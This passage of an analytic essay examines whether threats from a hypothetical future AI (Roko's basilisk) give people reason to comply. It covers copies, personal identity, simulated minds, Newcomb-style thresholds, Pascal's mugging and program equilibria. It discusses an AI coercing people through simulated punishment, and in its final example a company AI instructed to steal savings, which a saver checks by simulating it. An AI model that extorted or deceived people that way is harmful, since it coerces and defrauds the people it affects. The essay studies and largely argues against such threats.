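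Elga's principle doesn't cover an inaccurate copy, because the copy and the original aren't in the same state. Suppose the guard tries to remember her grandmother's kitchen. The AI has to give her copy something to remember, so it invents a kitchen with a blue door. The copy accepts this because she has nothing to compare it with, but the original remembers a green door. The guard still can't reassure herself by remembering a green door, because for all she knows the AI invented that one. To conclude that she may be a copy, though, she has to assume that the same reasoning applies to people who are only loosely similar, as defenders of the plan for restraining AIs do. If she knows how the copies differ from her, she can rule out being one of them. For example, if she knows that the AI simulates only men, she can conclude that she isn't one of its simulations.

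She also has to believe that the copies exist. Elga's principle divides her confidence among people in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to give equal odds to every situation that would feel the same. Doing so would require each of us to think we were as likely as not to be brains in vats. If she gives a probability of *q* to the existence of *n* copies, and her own experience doesn't change that figure, her chance of being a copy is *qn*/(*n* + 1). This is less than *q* however many copies there are.

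Someone who has only read about a future AI is therefore in a very different position from Dr. Evil. No reliable source has told her that duplicates of her exist, and the missing information is a good reason to doubt that an AI could ever make an accurate one. An AI separated from her by centuries can't send her a message, and it can't send one to a copy of her without making the copy distinguishable from her. Dr. Evil and the guard could both receive threats because they lived at the same time as the people or machine threatening them.

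### Whether harm to the copy is harm to the original

Dr. Evil surrenders because he might be Dup, so his problem doesn't depend on the two being the same person. The clerk's case is different because the AI isn't trying to make anyone in 1850 unsure who he is. Rewarding or punishing the reconstructed man matters to the clerk's own interests only if that man is the clerk, or is related to him in a way that gives him a similar reason to care.

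According to theories of psychological continuity, a person at one time is the same as a person at another if a chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects them. Most versions require the earlier mental states to cause the later ones in the right way. An emulation made from a detailed brain scan might qualify. A reconstruction from letters and guesswork mostly would not, because the original person's childhood didn't cause the childhood memories that the AI made up, even if they happened to be correct.

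According to bodily theories of personal identity, a person survives only as long as their body, or enough of their brain, continues to exist and function. A program in a data centre has neither the body nor the brain of the clerk it was modelled on, so on these theories it is not him, and rewarding or punishing it would not reward or punish him.

Bernard Williams defended a bodily view in the 1950s with an example much like the clerk's. He imagined a man named Charles who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories, and whose claims all fit the historical evidence. The same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert, and two men can't both be Fawkes. Since neither has a better claim to be him, Williams concluded that fitting the evidence isn't enough to make even one man Fawkes. The same problem arises for an AI with incomplete records, which could make any of 2ᴺ clerks, each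 with an equally good claim.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is psychological connection, which can be stronger or weaker, rather than identity. He described a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys her body and builds an exact replica on Mars. If the machine malfunctions and leaves the original alive, there are two people, and they can't both be her. The replica is still as closely connected to her earlier life as it would have been if the machine had worked. Parfit thought it would be strange for her concern about the replica to depend on what had happened to a different body.

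| Is harm to the copy harm to the original? | Exact copy, original still alive | Exact copy, original dead | Copy based largely on guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychological continuity** | Usually not, because the original has the better claim | Yes, if a brain scan is an acceptable link | Probably not |
| **Bodily continuity** | No | No | No |
| **Parfit** | No, but she has a similar reason to care | She has a similar reason to care, whether or not it is her | She has a weaker reason to care |

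An AI could therefore affect the clerk's own interests only if it made an accurate copy of his mind and that copy counted as the same person. It has little chance of making such a copy, and philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes someone the same person. The clerk might still care about the copy as he would about a stranger, if the copy were conscious.

### Whether a model can have experiences

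In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky worries that an AI looking for the most accurate model of a person might create a person by accident. Astronomers made their best predictions of the planets by tracking a simplified version of each one from moment to moment. If an AI modelled a man's thoughts this way and asked the model whether it was conscious, the model would answer yes for much the same reasons as the man. Yudkowsky thinks such a model might be a person, though "not necessarily the same person". An AI that tested and discarded millions of models might create and destroy millions of people.

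Yudkowsky proposed that programmers look for a "nonperson predicate", a test that gives 1 for every program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for every program that isn't. A 0 therefore means that the program is not a person and the AI may safely run it. The AI shouldn't run a program that gets a 1, even though it may be harmless. A test that always gave 1 would never make a dangerous mistake, but it would forbid every program. A useful test would quickly clear most of the models an AI needs. Programmers could also use several tests, since a 0 from any of them would be enough to clear a program. Yudkowsky said he had no useful test to offer.

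Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows whether a model that leaves out most of the detail is safe, because its simplified parts still affect one another and might together amount to a mind. When the economist Robin Hanson asked why an AI couldn't solve the problem itself, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Other readers doubted that there is a sharp line between people and everything else.

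His worry is reasonable for emulations of whole brains, but it doesn't follow that accurate predictions always require a conscious model. An AI could use a woman's past donations to predict correctly that she will donate to a cause. Nobody knows at what point between a list of donations and a full emulation a model might begin to have experiences, or whether even a full emulation would have any.

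Functionalists think that experiences depend on what the parts of a system do, not on what those parts are made of. To support a related view, David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a man's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The man would behave as before, and it is hard to believe that his experiences would fade without his noticing. If that is right, a sufficiently detailed emulation would be conscious.

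John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. He thought consciousness depends on the brain's physical processes, which a program only describes. Supporters of integrated information theory also deny that an ordinary computer could be conscious, because they think consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. A conventional computer's parts do this very differently from a brain's, even when the computer runs an exact emulation of a brain. Functionalists reply that thinking may be more like arithmetic than like a storm, since a simulated sum is a real sum. No experiment has settled the dispute, because both sides expect the same behaviour from an emulation.

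Philosophers also disagree about whether running exactly the same mind twice produces twice as much experience or the same experience in two places. If it is the same experience, several million identical copies might matter no more than one.

This dispute also affects whether the guard could be a copy. If computers can't have experiences, the copies in the box feel nothing, so the fact that she feels anything shows that she is outside it. If she thinks there is an even chance that computers can have experiences, her chance of being a copy is at most one half, even if she believes everything else the AI has told her.

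## How accurate must the model be before a threat gives a reason to comply?

An AI could punish a person based on a forecast of one of her choices, without copying her. The forecast might often be wrong. Whether the threat still gives her a reason to comply depends on how much she would give up by complying, how bad the punishment would be, and how likely the AI is to exist, keep its word and check her choice.

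### A predictor barely better than a coin

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is usually almost infallible, but Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, shows that the puzzle works with a very poor one. Suppose the player thinks the forecast will be right with probability *A* if she takes both boxes and *B* if she takes only the opaque one. Her expected winnings are

opaque box only: *B* × $1,000,000

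both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *A*) × $1,000,000.

The first sum is larger when *A* + *B* − 1 is more than 0.001, or equivalently when the average of *A* and *B* is more than 0.5005. So she should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. A predictor could reach that figure by reproducing her reasoning correctly in one case out of a thousand and tossing a coin in the other 999.

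This calculation follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. She counts what the act would reveal as well as what it would cause. Lewis gives the general accuracy threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the million is worth only a hundred times as much to her as the thousand, the predictor has to be right 50.5 per cent of the time.

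An AI's model of a person could be very inaccurate and still matter to her decision, at least on evidential reasoning, so she can't dismiss the threat just because the model is imperfect.

### The condition for a threat

Let *c* be what compliance costs her and *h* how bad the punishment would be for her. (If the AI could mistreat only a copy, *h* is however much she would mind that, which may be nothing.) Let *q* be the probability that the AI exists and keeps its word, and *s* the share of people it checks. Among those it checks, it punishes refusers at a rate *t* and compliers, by mistake, at a rate *f*. Her expected losses are

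if she refuses: *q* × *s* × *t* × *h*

if she complies: *c* + *q* × *s* × *f* × *h*.

Complying pays only if

*q* × *s* × (*t* − *f*) × *h* > *c*.

The gap *t* − *f* is how much her choice changes her chance of punishment, and it plays the same role as *A* + *B* − 1 in Newcomb's problem. An AI that punished everyone would have a gap of zero, so nobody would have a reason to comply.

The table shows the gap required when compliance costs 1,000 and the punishment costs 1,000,000.

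| Chance that the AI exists and keeps its word | Share of people it checks | The gap must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Everyone | 0.001 |
| Certain | One in ten | 0.01 |
| Certain | One in a thousand | 1 (impossible) |
| 1 in 100 | Everyone | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | One in ten | 1 (impossible) |

The gap is at most 1, which happens if the AI punishes every refuser it checks and no compliers. If it checks one person in a thousand, refusers have an expected loss of only 1,000 even when the model is perfect, which is no more than they would lose by complying.

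The threat looks strong only in the first row, which assumes that she is certain the AI will exist, keep its word and check her. Nobody has a good way to estimate *q*, partly because it is unclear why an AI would keep its word. The demand in Roko's post, all of a person's spare income, was also large. If giving that up were half as bad for someone as the punishment, the gap would have to be more than 0.5 even if *q* and *s* were both 1.

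A person who complies may also lose more than the AI demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages other people to make threats, so paying an extortionist $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000. If the total loss from complying is 5,000 instead of 1,000, every figure in the last column is five times as high.

The condition for rewards has the same form. If a reward is worth *g* to her, and the AI rewards compliers at a rate *a* and refusers by mistake at a rate *b*, complying pays only if

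*q* × *s* × (*a* − *b*) × *g* > *c*.

If the reward is the extra million dollars of basic income that Bensinger's reader suggested, *g* is 1,000,000 and the same table applies. But the side effects differ. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that someone who accepts a good bargain encourages others to offer bargains, not to threaten her.

### Accurate forecasts that give no reason

The gap is different from accuracy as people usually measure it. Suppose 990 people out of 1,000 refuse a demand and 10 comply.

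| How the AI chooses whom to punish | Refusers punished | Compliers punished | People judged correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It punishes everyone | 990 | 10 | 99% | 0 |
| It uses a weak model | 594 | 4 | 60% | 0.2 |

The first method gives nobody a reason to comply, even though it is right about almost everyone. The second is wrong about 400 people, but its gap is two hundred times the minimum in the first row of the earlier table. Today's digital twins might do about as well as the second method. A correlation of 0.2 between forecasts and choices, close to the average in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, would give a gap of 0.2 if half of all people complied and the AI punished half of all people.

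But a gap across a whole population may not apply to any particular person in it. Suppose nine in ten people comply in a northern town and one in ten in a southern town of equal size, and the AI punishes everyone in the south. It punishes 90 per cent of all refusers and 10 per cent of all compliers, so the gap is 0.8. A woman in the southern town knows that she lives there, and the AI will punish her whether or not she complies, so for her the gap is zero.

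The rates *t* and *f* should therefore be the rates among people who share everything she already knows about herself. This makes the condition much harder to meet than one might expect from the figure of 50.05 per cent. Models of people get much of their accuracy from facts such as age, religion, work and past behaviour, which people know about themselves. To give her a reason to comply, a model must also detect something about how she makes this decision. A model might be able to, since people don't fully understand their own habits of thought, but nobody has measured how large the gap between *t* and *f* would then be.

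### When the forecast is already made

If an AI waits to see what the person it threatens does, her choice causes its response. The condition then applies under all the main decision theories, and only the numbers are in dispute.

They disagree when she can't affect the forecast. Lewis observes that the forecast could come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no influence on it. For example, an AI might someday forecast her choice after she has made it, using only a brain scan taken beforehand.

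Under causal decision theory, the threat then gives her no reason to comply, for the same reason that the theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Lewis held this view and would have taken the thousand dollars however reliable the predictor was. Under evidential decision theory, the condition applies because her choice is evidence about the forecast. Under timeless decision theory, it applies only to the part of the gap that comes from the AI working through the same reasoning as she does. Suppose the AI makes its forecast from her school reports, which she has never seen. An evidential reasoner may count that correlation, but a timeless reasoner shouldn't, since the reports would be the same even if she had reasoned differently about the threat.

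Someone who follows causal decision theory could still take one box if she were unsure whether the predictor had already acted. *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* (Weber 2016) treats the puzzle as a game and represents the player's confidence in the predictor as the probability that she moves first. She takes one box if this probability is above a threshold and both if it is below. With the usual prizes, a chance of more than one in a thousand that the opaque box's contents still depend on her choice would be enough for her to take one box. A causal theorist who suspects that she is herself the simulation used to make the prediction is in a similar position.

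None of this requires a copy of her whole mind. Lewis says a replica predicts well if it matches her in the respects relevant to the decision, and that it could be a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, so he regards the prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each prisoner's choice serves as a forecast of the other's. A fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica but may still be good enough.

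Timeless decision theory makes a similar point about rules. Two strangers who split a restaurant bill by the same rule will get the same figure, though neither could have guessed what the other would order. An AI might likewise predict how someone would respond to a threat if it knew the rule she used to decide, without knowing unrelated things about her, such as her childhood memories. This works best for people who have a simple rule, such as always refusing. If a person is torn, and her answer depends on her mood, her memories and the last argument she heard, a model would have to include much more of her mind.

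### Checking only some people

An AI could save computing by modelling a random sample of people, much as a railway inspects only some tickets. If the fare is $3 and inspectors check one passenger in twenty, a fine of more than $60 makes paying the fare cheaper on average. But checking one person in a thousand reduces everyone's incentive a thousandfold, along with the computing. People who know they have left no records for an AI to work from would have no incentive at all, like passengers who know that inspectors never board the night train.

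The AI might instead use a sample to judge everybody. Suppose it models a few thousand people and pays each of the 8 billion people alive $1 million multiplied by the fraction of the sample who complied. If everyone complies, everyone gets the full million, and if a tenth do, everyone gets $100,000. Complying costs $1,000, but one person's compliance raises the expected payment to each person by only about a hundredth of a cent, so each person does better by keeping the $1,000 and collecting whatever the others' compliance brings. If everyone free-rides in this way, nobody gets anything.

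Someone who follows evidential or timeless decision theory might not free-ride. If more than one person in a thousand decides as she does, her complying is correlated with more than $1,000 of extra reward for her.

Free-riding also came up in a discussion of whole civilisations in the comments on Tom Davidson's post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. Acausal trade is a deal between agents who can't communicate, in which each gives the other something because it expects the other to do the same. Davidson argues that a trader would want to simulate our world because we are almost able to make deals that bind our successors. A simulation would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. He adds that people who simulated us for entertainment would have the same information and could sell it to the traders, who would then need to run fewer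 simulations of their own.

One objection in the thread was that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders would have to simulate a sample and use its statistics to decide how to trade. Each civilisation could then receive gifts from others that had never simulated it and give nothing in return, while hardly changing the statistics. If enough of them did this, trade might collapse.

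The reply was that more civilisations also means more simulators. If each civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average, however many civilisations there are. A civilisation could then give only to those it had simulated and seen being generous to the ones they simulate. If *N* civilisations each simulate *m* others at random, any one simulator has about an *m*/*N* chance of picking a given civilisation. There are about *N* simulators, so each civilisation can expect about *m* checks. A stingy one therefore loses about *m* gifts even in a large universe, which answers the worry that sampling makes the incentive vanish.

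It leaves a problem of computing power. To see whether a simulated civilisation is generous to those it simulates, the simulator has to run that civilisation's own simulations, which may contain more simulations. If each civilisation simulates a million others, every extra level multiplies the work by a million unless someone finds a shortcut. The reply also suggested that simulators could insert their own universe among those that the simulated civilisation examines, so that the two deal directly with each other. That would shorten the chain, but the simulation would have to contain a model of its own simulator. The reply left open whether civilisations could achieve this.

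Information obtained through trade could also be unrepresentative. Another commenter pointed out that people who run simulations for entertainment might repeat an event ten times and keep the most dramatic result. A more basic doubt was that every known formal decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can be very sure that acausal trade happens at all. Davidson thinks acausal trade follows from many plausible theories, but has written elsewhere that it depends on which theories agents accept and how closely they think their decisions match.

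The reply about numbers doesn't help a single AI that threatens people. People don't simulate the AI in return, so a larger population doesn't add more simulators. Suppose the AI can model ten million people. If it chooses them from the 8 billion now alive, it checks one in 800, and with the figures used above the gap must be more than 0.8. If it chooses from the 100 billion who have ever lived, it checks one in 10,000, and no gap is large enough.

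### Pascal's mugging

A threatener could try raising *h*, just as a railway that cuts its inspections can raise its fines. However small *q*, *s* and the gap are, the condition holds if *h* is large enough. A threat of extreme enough harm would then give everyone a reason to comply, however little evidence there was for it.

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, describing a mugger who threatens enormous harm. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promised reward. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return, so the expected gain is 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ = 100 days, compared with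 the one day he would give up. Pascal finds no flaw in this calculation and hands over the wallet.

A mugger who makes threats may be easier to resist than one who offers a trade. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that someone who commits herself to ignoring all threats and accepting only mutually beneficial trades has nothing to fear from Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat. But that policy doesn't help Pascal in Bostrom's version, where the mugger offers a trade.

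Pascal's mistake may be to assign the same probability to every promise, whatever its size. Early in the dialogue he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, and a much lower chance that he would bring 20,000. In *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom, Baumann (2009) remarks that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. If the chance of delivery falls at least as fast as the promise grows, larger promises are no more attractive than smaller ones.

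Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue from there. Their Pascal sets the chance that he will receive *x* promised days of bliss at

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)).

For one day, this probability is about one in a billion. The expected gain is *x* times the probability, which is always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that if he was going to promise *x* days, another 2ˣ people are silently promising the same. When Pascal adds up the possibilities, the expected gain no longer has any limit. He could choose a new formula that shrinks faster, but the mugger could then tell a bigger story. Pascal's only reason to prefer the new formula would also be that it lets him keep his wallet.

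Some philosophers would let Pascal ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Hiller and Hasan reject this as a general rule, because anyone can divide an ordinary danger into many possibilities that are each very unlikely. For example, the mugger might knock Pascal out at any one of a quadrillion instants. Each possibility is negligible, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore them all and stay within reach.

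### Rival threateners

Hiller and Hasan prefer a reply modelled on an old objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods and some might punish belief. A stranger in the alley points out that another magician might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he kept his wallet. Pascal therefore has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for not paying. The mugger's trick worked only while Pascal overlooked equally remote possibilities that favoured keeping the wallet. This reply doesn't justify ignoring small risks in general. Moving away from the mugger, for example, makes a blow less likely, and no equal and opposite risk cancels that benefit.

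They add that a being with unlimited powers would have little need for a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no powers. This argument applies only partly to a future AI, which could want people to have helped it before it existed. The mugger made Pascal an offer in person, but nobody has received a demand from a future AI, so people have had to imagine what it would ask for.

Yudkowsky said in his original post that rival possibilities don't solve the mugging, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution either. *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a discussion on Less Wrong, applies the question to threats from AIs. It argues that one possible AI might punish people for obeying another, and that we know too little about future AIs to favour either. A commenter answers that people will build an AI to do something useful, even if it goes wrong later,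 rather than pick one at random from all possible minds. On this view, some kinds of AI are much more likely than others, so opposite threats don't automatically cancel. The original post also raises a difficulty for its own argument, that many different AIs might all want people to have supported AI research.

The commenter is right that the probabilities are uneven. But the fact that people will build useful AIs is little evidence of whether those AIs would punish anyone for decisions made decades earlier, or which decisions they would punish. Different AIs could also have reason to make opposite demands. Helping one AI to be built first makes its competitors less likely to be built, so a competitor that punished people at all might punish those who had helped its rival.

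If the stakes are moderate, a rival AI's threat can remove the reason to comply without exactly cancelling the first AI's threat. Suppose punishment means a loss of 1,000,000 units and compliance a loss of 1,000. The first AI has a 1 per cent chance of existing and keeping its word, in which case it punishes half of those who refuse it. The rival has a 0.9 per cent chance, and punishes half of those who comply with the first. The first AI never punishes people who comply with it, and the rival never punishes people who refuse the first.

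| | Expected loss with the first AI only | Expected loss with both |
|---|---|---|
| **She refuses** | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **She complies** | 1,000 | 5,500 |

With only the first AI, she should comply. The rival reverses this even though it is less likely to exist.

The estimates must be very precise when the stakes are enormous. If each punishment means a loss of a trillion, complying is better by about 500 million, because the difference between a 1 and a 0.9 per cent chance now outweighs everything else. Refusing would be better only if the rival's chance were no more than two in a billion below the first AI's. Nobody can estimate the chances of imaginary AIs that precisely. A slightly different guess would reverse her decision, and so would the next argument she heard. Hiller and Hasan would say that she has no reason to expect more from one side than the other and should treat them as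 equal. That seems a sensible way to handle ignorance, but it doesn't prove that the chances are equal, and anyone who finds even a slight reason to favour one side faces the original problem again.

A threat gives a person a reason to comply only if complying makes punishment sufficiently less likely. Some people find no comfort in rival threateners because, if one AI punishes refusal and another punishes compliance, she is punished either way. The second column of the table shows that she does expect to lose more than 4,000 whatever she does. But a loss she faces either way gives her no reason to comply, and complying would make her lose another 1,000, so she should refuse.

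The losses in the table also depend on the 1 per cent and 0.9 per cent, which are invented for the example. Someone who imagines AIs that punish refusal should also imagine AIs that reward it, and others that treat everyone well whatever they did. She has no evidence that the bad possibilities outweigh the good ones. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, written for people distressed by the idea, says that such extortion doesn't work on humans, and that even if there were an exception, thinking about it would presumably do more harm than good.

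## Must the threatened person also be able to model the AI?

An AI has a reason to carry out a threat only if the person it threatens can tell whether it will. In the case of Alice and Bob, Alice has read the program that Bob will use to reward or punish her. If the program punished no one, she would know that and keep her money, so what is in the program affects what she does.

Suppose instead that Alice can't read the program and has to guess what it does. Her guess doesn't depend on which program Bob actually has, so he gets the same amount of money whether or not it punishes her, and punishing her only makes him worse off.

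### What Bob gains by following through

Let *V* be what Alice's payment is worth to Bob, and *K* what it costs him to punish her. Let *p*₁ be the chance that she pays if his program really does punish people who refuse, and *p*₀ the chance that she pays if it doesn't. Bob can expect

if he follows through: *p*₁*V* − (1 − *p*₁)*K*

if he doesn't: *p*₀*V*.

Following through is better for him only if

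(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* > (1 − *p*₁)*K*.

Suppose Alice's payment is worth 1,000 to Bob and punishing her costs him 10. If Alice can read his program and pays only if it would punish her for refusing, he gets 1,000 with a program that punishes refusal and nothing with one that doesn't. If she can't read it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that she pays out of worry, he gets 192 on average with a program that punishes refusal and 200 with one that never punishes.

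The formula matters only if Bob follows something like timeless decision theory and asks which policy would have done best. Under causal decision theory, he would never follow through.

A reader on Less Wrong asked why an AI couldn't reason that punishing people makes compliance slightly more likely. In the example, a gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ of less than one percentage point would be enough. But the gap can exist only if the threatened person follows the AI's actual reasoning closely enough that she would have reached a different conclusion about a different AI. A person alive today gets her picture of a future AI from blog posts, films and her own imagination, and she would have the same picture whatever the AI eventually did.

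Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered his argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its source code. But knowing the argument doesn't give anyone the source code. One reader pointed out that understanding a decision theory, however deeply, is different from being an agent that runs on it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In a 2014 Reddit thread, Yudkowsky began with the objection, raised by Roko's first readers, that the AI gains nothing by carrying out its threat. He didn't think this settled the matter, because this objection relies on causal decision theory, and rival theories such as his own might allow an agent to carry out a threat after the event.

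Yudkowsky's main argument was that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail by an AI, even if they were trying to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would most like the other to cooperate while she defects, so a player has to know a great deal about the other to cooperate with confidence. For an AI that makes threats, the equivalent of defecting is to let people believe in the punishment and never carry it out. The AI then gets whatever the threat could achieve without having to punish anyone. A person could rule this out only if she knew the AI extremely well.

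He also saw no reason why anyone would try. Two AIs that knew a lot about each other and badly wanted to cooperate might work to establish trust, but a person who worked as hard to verify a threat would only give the AI a reason to carry it out.

Yudkowsky said he was withholding other obstacles in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described. Nobody can evaluate those, but the argument about knowledge doesn't depend on them. People know far more about AI now than they did in 2014, but they still can't read the program of an AI that nobody has built.

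### Refusing threats and accepting deals

Even if Alice could read Bob's program, she wouldn't have to give in. Suppose paying Bob would make her worse off by 10 and him better off by 10. He could threaten a punishment that would make her worse off by 50 and him by 1, or promise a reward that would make her better off by 15 and him worse off by 4.

| Bob's policy | Alice refuses | Alice pays |
|---|---|---|
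| **Leave her alone** | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice −10, Bob +10 |
| **Punish her if she refuses** | Alice −50, Bob −1 | Alice −10, Bob +10 |
| **Reward her if she pays** | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice +5, Bob +6 |

If Bob can predict that Alice refuses all threats, threatening her leaves him with −1 and leaving her alone leaves him with 0, so he has no reason to threaten. If she refused his promises as well, both would miss a deal that makes them better off. Her best policy is therefore to refuse threats and accept mutually beneficial deals. Yudkowsky called this the "obvious equilibrium" in his angry reply to Roko in 2010, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved it formally. (An equilibrium is a set of policies that nobody can improve on by changing only their own.)

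States adopt similar policies. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld compared a government's rule against negotiating with terrorists to a line in its source code. Other countries and groups can read the rule and plan accordingly.

The policy requires Alice to tell threats from offers, which isn't always easy. If Bob has been giving her a pension and says he will stop unless she pays him, whether this is a threat depends on whether she was entitled to the pension. Roko's case is clearer, because a person whom the AI punished for keeping her spare income would be worse off than if the AI had never considered influencing her.

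A promise has the same follow-through problem as a threat. Once Alice has paid, Bob can save 4 by keeping the reward, so she has little reason to count on a reward from an AI she can't predict. But unlike with a threat, she has a reason to find out whether the promise is reliable, because they both gain if it is.

### Simulations inside simulations

If Alice and Bob must each predict the other by simulation, they face an infinite regress. Alice simulates Bob to see what he will do. His choice depends on hers, so the simulated Bob simulates Alice, who simulates Bob, and so on.

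Researchers study this problem with "program games", in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. In Oesterheld's example, each program can either take $1 for its owner or give $3 to the other owner, so both owners get $3 if both programs give and $1 if both take. A player could encourage giving by submitting a program that runs its opponent and copies its choice, but if both players do this, each program keeps simulating the other and neither program finishes.

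An early solution was a program that gives only if its opponent is an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, neither can do better by submitting something else. But the players have to agree on the exact text beforehand, because one extra space in either program makes both of them take the $1.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes stopping the regress at random. His program gives the $3 immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies it. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending at every level. The innermost program gives, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so on up to the two real programs. The chance of exactly *k* simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏε, so the expected number is

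(1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 0.01, this comes to 99 simulations. A program that always takes the $1 does badly, because its opponent gives only 1 per cent of the time. Its owner can expect $1.03, compared with $3 if the program gives.

Filan objects that this back and forth seems wasteful. Oesterheld agrees but suggests that software could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running every step.

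With more than two players, the method may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers three programs that each simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so if ε is 0.01, the tenth level has more than 900 simulations on average. The paper proposes programs that share a source of random numbers and use it to limit how deep the simulations can go. These programs are certain to finish, but when ε is small their average running time is still infinite. Storing and reusing results makes the average finite, because most of the simulations are duplicates.

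The same trick might help the civilisations discussed in the debate about acausal trade, which simulate one another's simulations. It would save work only if the same civilisations kept reappearing in the same circumstances.

A simulated program in these games can't tell that it is simulated, so it is in much the same position as Dr. Evil's duplicate. Kovarik (2024) also finds connections with self-locating beliefs in a related scenario.

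A person facing a future AI can't start the chain, because she would have to run the AI and a vague picture of it isn't a program she can run. Filan objects that Oesterheld's program will cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, although the rock would be the same whatever the program did. Oesterheld thinks this could sometimes be sensible, because somebody might be simulating how the program treats rocks. But without a reason to suspect that, the program gains nothing by cooperating with the rock. A person who obeys an AI she has imagined is in a similar position, because what she imagines doesn't respond to the real AI's choices.

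### Short proofs instead of simulations

Programs can also avoid the regress by proving things about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to design programs that cooperate without being exact copies. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb explains why two of these programs don't get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement *P*, if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

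Let *P* be the statement "both programs cooperate". If *P* is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate itself, which makes *P* true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

The original argument lets the programs search for proofs forever. In 2019 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proved a version for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are high enough.

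Critch later argued that distant civilisations would rely on arguments like this more than on simulations. A nested simulation has to run every layer, while a proof about a nested situation can be a few lines long. His example is Payor's lemma, which has a six-line proof and is a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that *x* is true whenever it is provable that *x*'s provability implies *x*, then according to the lemma it can prove *x*. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that", a system that can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* can also prove *x*.

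Oesterheld told Filan that his random-stopping program, which simulates its opponent, and a proof-based program would cooperate with each other. The proof-based program can show that if it cooperates, the random-stopping program will too, because that program either cooperates immediately or copies it. Oesterheld takes up the question in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

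However, *A failed solution to open-source game theory* calls proving how an arbitrary program will behave "very challenging". Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to do this for a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values that are hard to interpret. Oesterheld and Filan treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents having good reasons to believe things about each other.

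These theorems also don't show that agents who reason about each other must reach any particular outcome. If two programs each look for a proof that the other will defect, and defect when they find one, the same reasoning makes both defect. The outcome depends on which proof the programmers wrote them to look for. The theorems don't apply to a person who doesn't follow such a program, and she can't prove anything about a future AI's code without having it.

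### When simulation has a price

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, a saver with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company each make $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. If she can't simulate the AI, the company would steal often enough that she does better to decline.

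Now suppose that she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a test and see what it will do. Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company blindly. The company steals 7 per cent of the time. These numbers balance because each side is indifferent between its options:

trusting blindly: 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250

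simulating first: 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250.

The company can expect $25,000 whether it is honest or steals, since stealing succeeds one time in six. Both sides do better than if she had walked away, but there is another equilibrium in which she walks away without simulating.

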